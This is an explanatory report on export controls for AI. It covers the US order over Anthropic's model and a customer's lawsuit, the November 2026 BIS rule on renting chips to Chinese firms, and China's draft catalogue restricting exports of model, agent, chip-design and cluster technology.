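Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek a temporary block while the case continued.

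Legion claimed it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors who kept up with the best models would gain ground it could not recover.

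The facts favored Legion's challenge because it was an American company with Canadian staff and no apparent link to any military. But the usual statute on judicial review does not cover BIS's decisions, so Legion had to argue that officials had acted entirely outside their powers or had violated the Constitution.

The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No court appears to have ruled on the export question since. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. The next company to receive such a letter will probably face the same uncertainty Anthropic did.

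### Renting chips abroad

Before November, BIS required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to a company headquartered in China, even if the company's data centre was in Malaysia. But BIS did not treat renting out chips as an export, so a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them over the internet to the Chinese company, which could train the same model on them.

BIS began to address this in January 2026, when it made some chip sales to China possible. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions for those sales. The rule that took effect on 19 November went much further. It concerns data centres that serve companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Suppliers need a licence to export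 advanced chips or servers, or transfer them within a foreign country, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to these companies. BIS will review applications case by case, without presuming refusal.

A data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that suppliers cannot escape the control by building a small number of US chips into a foreign-made system, because the usual allowance for a small share of American content does not apply.

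Shipping a chip to Malaysia is an export, and BIS has long attached conditions to how a buyer may use a product, so it did not have to decide whether renting out a computer is also an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* therefore concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Commerce had no similar basis for its order on Fable 5, because Anthropic was not shipping anything to its customers.

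### What counts as significant

BIS defines significant computing power as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s. The total can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones that share work and data as a single system.

About 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take roughly four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used to train V3. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the abandoned rule on model weights. The limit therefore allows a single site to train a model on the scale of the best Chinese ones of late 2024, but makes training one of the largest models there impractical.

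The table shows how the new provision applies to chips that a data centre operator buys to rent out. A separate requirement may apply to the shipment itself, depending on the country.

| Customer and computing power | Does the new provision require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia (15.8 million TPP) | Yes |
| The same subsidiary rents 500 (7.9 million) | No |
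| It rents 500 in each of two linked data centres (15.8 million) | Yes |
| A French company rents 1,000 in Malaysia | No |
| A Chinese online shop rents 1,000 in Malaysia to recommend products | No |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 in Virginia that never left the United States | Apparently no |

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would help little with training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data. It would work much better for running a finished model, since separate sites can answer different users. Clusters exposed a similar weakness in the old controls on supercomputers.

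The rule refers to data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only for an export or a transfer within a foreign country. The licence requirement therefore doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, such as those in a Virginia data centre. The government can watch an American data centre more easily than a foreign one, but a Chinese customer can train the same model in either.

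### Why recommender systems are exempt

A recommender system predicts what a person will want to buy or watch next. Chinese shopping and video apps have many customers outside China and need a lot of computing power to choose what each one sees. Recommender systems cannot write exploits or help design weapons, and the rule exempts commercial ones because the Bureau of Industry and Security believes they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced general models.

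This distinction between uses is sensible, but it is harder to check than a distinction between chips because the same machines could rank videos one day and train a language model the next. The data centre would have to trust the customer's word or monitor the customer's work closely enough to tell the difference. Some developers also build recommenders with the transformer design used in language models, so identifying the type of program may not be enough to distinguish the two uses.

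Unlike the June order, the rule exempts a large amount of ordinary business. BIS could also remove the exemption later if customers abused it.

### Arguments over the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. (The title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.) The rule lists the dangers as better weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. If those dangers justify limits on selling chips to a Chinese company, they seem to justify limits on renting it the same chips.

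Stuttaford's *Nvidia* (2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, called the rule good and overdue news but warned that China might retaliate. The government was under pressure over chip smuggling at the time, and American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A few days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

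The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips going to American companies there are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Southeast Asian governments may reasonably object that an American cloud company in Malaysia can now get chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

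Other objections concern how the government made the rule. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS must now answer exporters' questions about a text and a threshold it did not produce. The rule also took effect before the public could comment, although BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

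Morrison Foerster objects that BIS made "contestable" statements about whether it was legal for earlier data centres to serve Chinese companies remotely. Operators had good reason to think it was, because BIS's advice since 2009 had supported such arrangements. A new limit on future rentals is much easier to defend than a suggestion that companies were already breaking the rules.

The rule will also be difficult to enforce. It requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A Chinese buyer can use a shell company, as the military university NUDT did. A start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore may fall outside the rule if it has no Chinese parent. Computing on rented chips does leave better evidence than a copied file, because the operator can see how many chips a customer uses. The operator can also cut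 the customer off at any time.

Reddie sees the Anthropic dispute as part of a shift from controlling objects, such as weights and chips, to controlling how people use AI. The November rule only partly fits that description, because BIS controls the use by controlling the chips. The rule could apply to hosted models if an American developer ran its model on exported chips in Singapore and sold answers to Chinese companies. Officials might argue that the developer was indirectly supplying computing power "to or for" those companies. Serving a few customers would take far fewer than 760 H100s, but a popular service might approach that number.

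The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a more direct power over remote use, and could cover the data centre in Virginia, but it does not appear to have become law. It would apply only to users abroad, so the part of the June order that covered foreigners living in the United States would still depend on whether a model's answer counts as a release.

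## China's technology export catalogue

China's government has been clearer than the US government about hosted access. In October 2026 it proposed to restrict exports of the technology behind its most advanced AI models, but said that foreign customers could keep using those models over the internet. The proposal also covers AI agents, chip design and methods for training on large clusters. The American rule on model weights, entry 4E091, did not cover training methods.

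### Prohibited, restricted and free

Since 2001 China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which lists know-how rather than goods. A company may not export prohibited technology, and it needs a licence to export restricted technology. To export technology that is not listed, it only has to register the contract.

Licensing has two stages. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to review the technology and decide. The exporter may not hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer or sign a contract without this letter, so the government can stop a deal before the two sides have agreed on a price. After signing, the exporter submits the contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence.

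The regulations define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation. This includes selling a patent, licensing a secret process or providing technical services. Because a transfer must cross the border to count, the regulations have no equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, which covers sharing technology with foreign employees inside the United States. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) notice *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025) confirms that technology with both military and civilian uses falls under a separate export-control system.

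The catalogue has always listed some technologies for reasons other than danger. These have included methods for making some traditional medicines and Xuan paper, which calligraphers use.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were competing to buy it, and its most valuable part was probably the recommendation algorithm. On 28 August, in the catalogue's first revision since 2008, the Chinese ministries restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The entry had no threshold, so it covered an online shop's recommendations as well as TikTok's.

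The revision did not mention TikTok. But Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance should consider suspending its talks, since the rules barred substantive negotiations without a letter of intent. ByteDance said it would comply. Two weeks later it turned Microsoft down and proposed a partnership in which Oracle would host American users' data while ByteDance kept the algorithm. The parties never completed that deal, mainly because American courts blocked Trump's ban on the app, which President Biden then dropped.

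Congress tried again in 2024, with a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The law also barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that a sale would involve exporting technology and need the ministry's approval. In January 2026 a joint venture majority-owned by Oracle and other investors took over the American app. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent and licensed the algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data.

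One line in the catalogue gave Beijing a veto over part of a sale that Washington had ordered. Court rulings, Trump's repeated extensions of the deadline and wider trade talks also shaped the result, but ByteDance still owns the algorithm. The control was fairly easy to maintain because the code was secret and a buyer would have wanted help from ByteDance's engineers. It also did little harm to ByteDance's business abroad, since the company could keep using the algorithm to choose videos for foreign viewers.

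The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips treats this technology the opposite way, by exempting commercial recommender systems.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2025

In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. They deleted 34, added 4 and amended 37. The additions included human gene editing and lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use. Recommendation algorithms stayed on the list. In a draft published a year earlier, the ministries had proposed restricting exports of technology for making solar-panel silicon wafers, but they left this out of the final version. In July 2025 they restricted exports of methods for making battery cathodes, about six months after proposing the restriction.

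### The talks of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the government was considering much stricter controls on AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered unreleased models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the talks began in June and covered both open and closed models, and the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

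Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China Policy interprets the order as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive.

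The order undid a purchase that the parties had already announced. If the catalogue had listed the technology, they would have known beforehand that it needed a licence.

### What the draft covers

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The table shows the main AI entries, mostly as the Chinese magazine South Reviews (2026) describes them.

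| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Agents | High-performing agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels |
| Chips | None reported | Design technology for advanced processors, memory and flash storage |
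| Computing clusters | None reported | Technology for linking and managing 10,000 or more AI chips |
| Information processing | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted searches for software flaws; voiceprint recognition |

The catalogue restricts the export of a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten.

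The first test uses the same number as the American control 4E091. Chinese officials had access to the American text through a Commerce Ministry website, which carried a translation by the think tank 赛迪智库, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025). But the number had also appeared in a 2023 American executive order, so the match does not prove that they copied the rule.

The second test will probably catch more Chinese models than the first, because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations by the American formula, or 9 × 10^24, which is less than a tenth of the computing threshold. The model is still restricted because of its size. South Reviews names three models with more than 2 trillion weights: Moonshot AI's Kimi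 K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. A developer could avoid this test by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion weights.

The ranking test is harder to avoid but harder to apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights, yet South Reviews puts it in the top ten. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the rankings can concern performance, use or efficiency, but the draft does not identify which rankings count. A model could be eighth on one list and fifteenth on another. Its position also depends on what competitors release, so a company cannot know before training whether its model will be restricted, and a restricted model may drop out of the top ten a few months later. However, a ranking test keeps the control up to date without officials having to revise a numerical threshold.

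Chinese law uses "core data" and "important data" for information whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest, with core data the more sensitive. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that these entries apply whatever the size of the model. A small model trained on power grid records could therefore be prohibited from export while a much more capable one needs only a licence. This has some logic, because models can memorise parts of their training data. But a company that collects text from many places may not know whether the text includes important data.

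The catalogue restricts the export of an agent that meets any one of three tests. The first is that it can divide a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in the division and 90 per cent success on the steps. The second is that it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once while meeting limits on time and consistency. The third is that it can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 per cent accuracy and combine three or more of them with similar success.

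These thresholds are not very high. If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of steps and cannot recover from a failure, it finishes a 20-step job only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). The percentages also depend on the tasks, since an agent that handles office errands reliably may often fail at repairing software. South Reviews expects the tests to affect agent frameworks from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI).

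A separate set of tests concerns agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. The controls apply only to agents that pass every test, including responding within 200 milliseconds, controlling at least ten units and beating 90 per cent of people at standard games. The tests seem aimed at military uses such as directing groups of drones, but South Reviews points out that they could also cover the software behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing AI. The companies could still sell the games abroad.

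The catalogue's chip entries cover designs rather than finished chips. One criterion is a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or below, which many Chinese chip companies already meet. South Reviews thinks the main purpose is to stop foreign joint-venture partners from taking the designs. Unlike the United States, which restricts sales of finished AI chips, China would let its companies sell the chips but restrict the knowledge of how to design them.

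The cluster entries include fault-tolerance software for training, which saves the model's progress, finds the broken part and restarts the work. Training on thousands of chips requires this because failures are frequent. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips in 2024. Other entries cover the connections between chips, the scheduling of their communications and the use of different kinds of chip in one cluster. The threshold of 10,000 chips spares universities and small companies. However, the same program can often run on 100 chips or 10,000, so it may be unclear when a program counts as cluster technology.

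### Moving a model and selling access to it

The ministry's test for all of this is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the ministry's answers for Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The table applies those answers to a restricted model that its developer has not published.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
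| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | Outside the control |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Outside the control |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an ordinary licence |
| Sells or licenses the technology to a foreign company | Needs an ordinary licence |
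| Runs or trains the model on servers that it rents from a foreign company | Unclear |

A British company can therefore build a product on ERNIE 5.0 through an API without a Chinese licence, but Baidu would need one to install the model in the British company's office. This is close to BIS's old position on cloud computing, which the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic contradicted.

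Lightweight versions fit the test less well, because the weights move abroad when a customer downloads them to a phone. The exemption makes practical sense, since a model that fits on a phone has far fewer than 2 trillion weights. But a small model can gain useful abilities from a restricted one through distillation. Foreign companies can also distil a restricted model through its API, and the draft does not treat the model's answers as an export.

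The last row matters most to Chinese developers, many of whom rent chips abroad because they cannot buy enough good ones at home. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, reports that researchers at major Chinese laboratories are asking for guidance on it. A Chinese laboratory that wants to train in Malaysia could need an American licence for the chips, under the American rule of November 2026, and a Chinese licence for the software it sends there.

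### Open-source releases

The draft treats past releases differently from future ones by exempting technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. The exemption covers the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed.

Publishing a restricted model for the first time appears to count as an export that qualifies for an automatic licence. The ministry says companies will be able to export almost as soon as they file. The same treatment applies to joint research abroad, work on international standards, and sending a chip design to a foreign factory.

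An automatic licence is less strict than the controls officials discussed in the summer, and it resembles the American rule of 2000 that let programmers publish encryption code after notifying the government. But unlike BIS under its 2025 rule, China's ministry would learn of every restricted model before publication, and could later make the licence less automatic without rewriting the catalogue entry. The licence is unlikely to cover a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data.

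### Registration and the final list

Since 16 October, when part of the announcement took immediate effect, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. It also covers deals that were already under way. Companies must report who is receiving the technology, where, for what use and at what price.

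Registration gives officials time to intervene, although it is not a request for permission. The change-of-control trigger would have covered a sale like that of Manus, at least while the technology was still in China. Running a model on a company's own servers abroad is not a listed trigger, although the ministry can require registration in other cases by notice. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. This suggests that the duty has not blocked ordinary business, though Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in presenting the policy favourably.

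The public could comment until 15 November. The ministry does not appear to have published the comments, and no final catalogue seems to have come out by early December. Two lawyers who took part in earlier consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adjusted several AI entries at companies' request, and that companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply. Earlier drafts took between six months and a year to become final. Entries can also be dropped before then, as happened with the draft on solar wafers.

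### Comparison with the American rule

| Layer | Entry 4E091 (2025, never enforced) | Chinese draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Models that meet a test of computing, size, rank or data |
| Training technology | No entry | Core model technology and software for the largest clusters |
| Training data | No entry | Use of sensitive data can bring a model under control |
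| Agents | No entry | Restricted by performance, or prohibited by use |
| Published weights | Excluded | Excluded once public; automatic licence for a new release |
| Hosted access | No limit | No limit on customers' access |
| Destination | Easier for companies from 18 allies | No list of favoured countries, but members of a Chinese-backed AI organisation get easier terms |

The Chinese draft covers more layers than any control the United States has put on AI models. It is the clearest case so far of a government extending export controls from models to the methods for making them. Officials proposed all the layers together, in a catalogue that had always been about know-how. China had no earlier control on weights with gaps to close. The draft still does not cover general tools, since the main Chinese frameworks, such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle, are open source.

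### Beijing's reasons and other readings

The ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. It argues that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that generates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that restricting exports helps keep AI under human control. The ministry's spokesperson adds in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) that most entries have specific technical thresholds, that products made with the technology are exempt, and that officials will remove technologies as they become outdated. Ren Qing, a Beijing lawyer quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), also considers the list well targeted.

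The security argument fits the entry on malicious code well. It does not explain the test of global rank, which measures competitiveness rather than danger, or the decision not to restrict hosted access. A group that wants help with hacking can use a model through an API, as the group that misused Anthropic's coding agent did.

Commercial protection explains more of the draft. Cui Fan, the professor who advised ByteDance in 2020, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that China wants to keep its intellectual property and research at home while selling access and operations abroad. South Reviews also describes the list as leverage in international talks on AI. The American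 letters on chip-design software served that purpose in 2025, and China could use individual licences the same way.

The main uncertainty for foreign users is whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. Even before the draft, Gradient Flow advised developers to have a second supplier ready and to watch how the leading Chinese laboratories released their next models.
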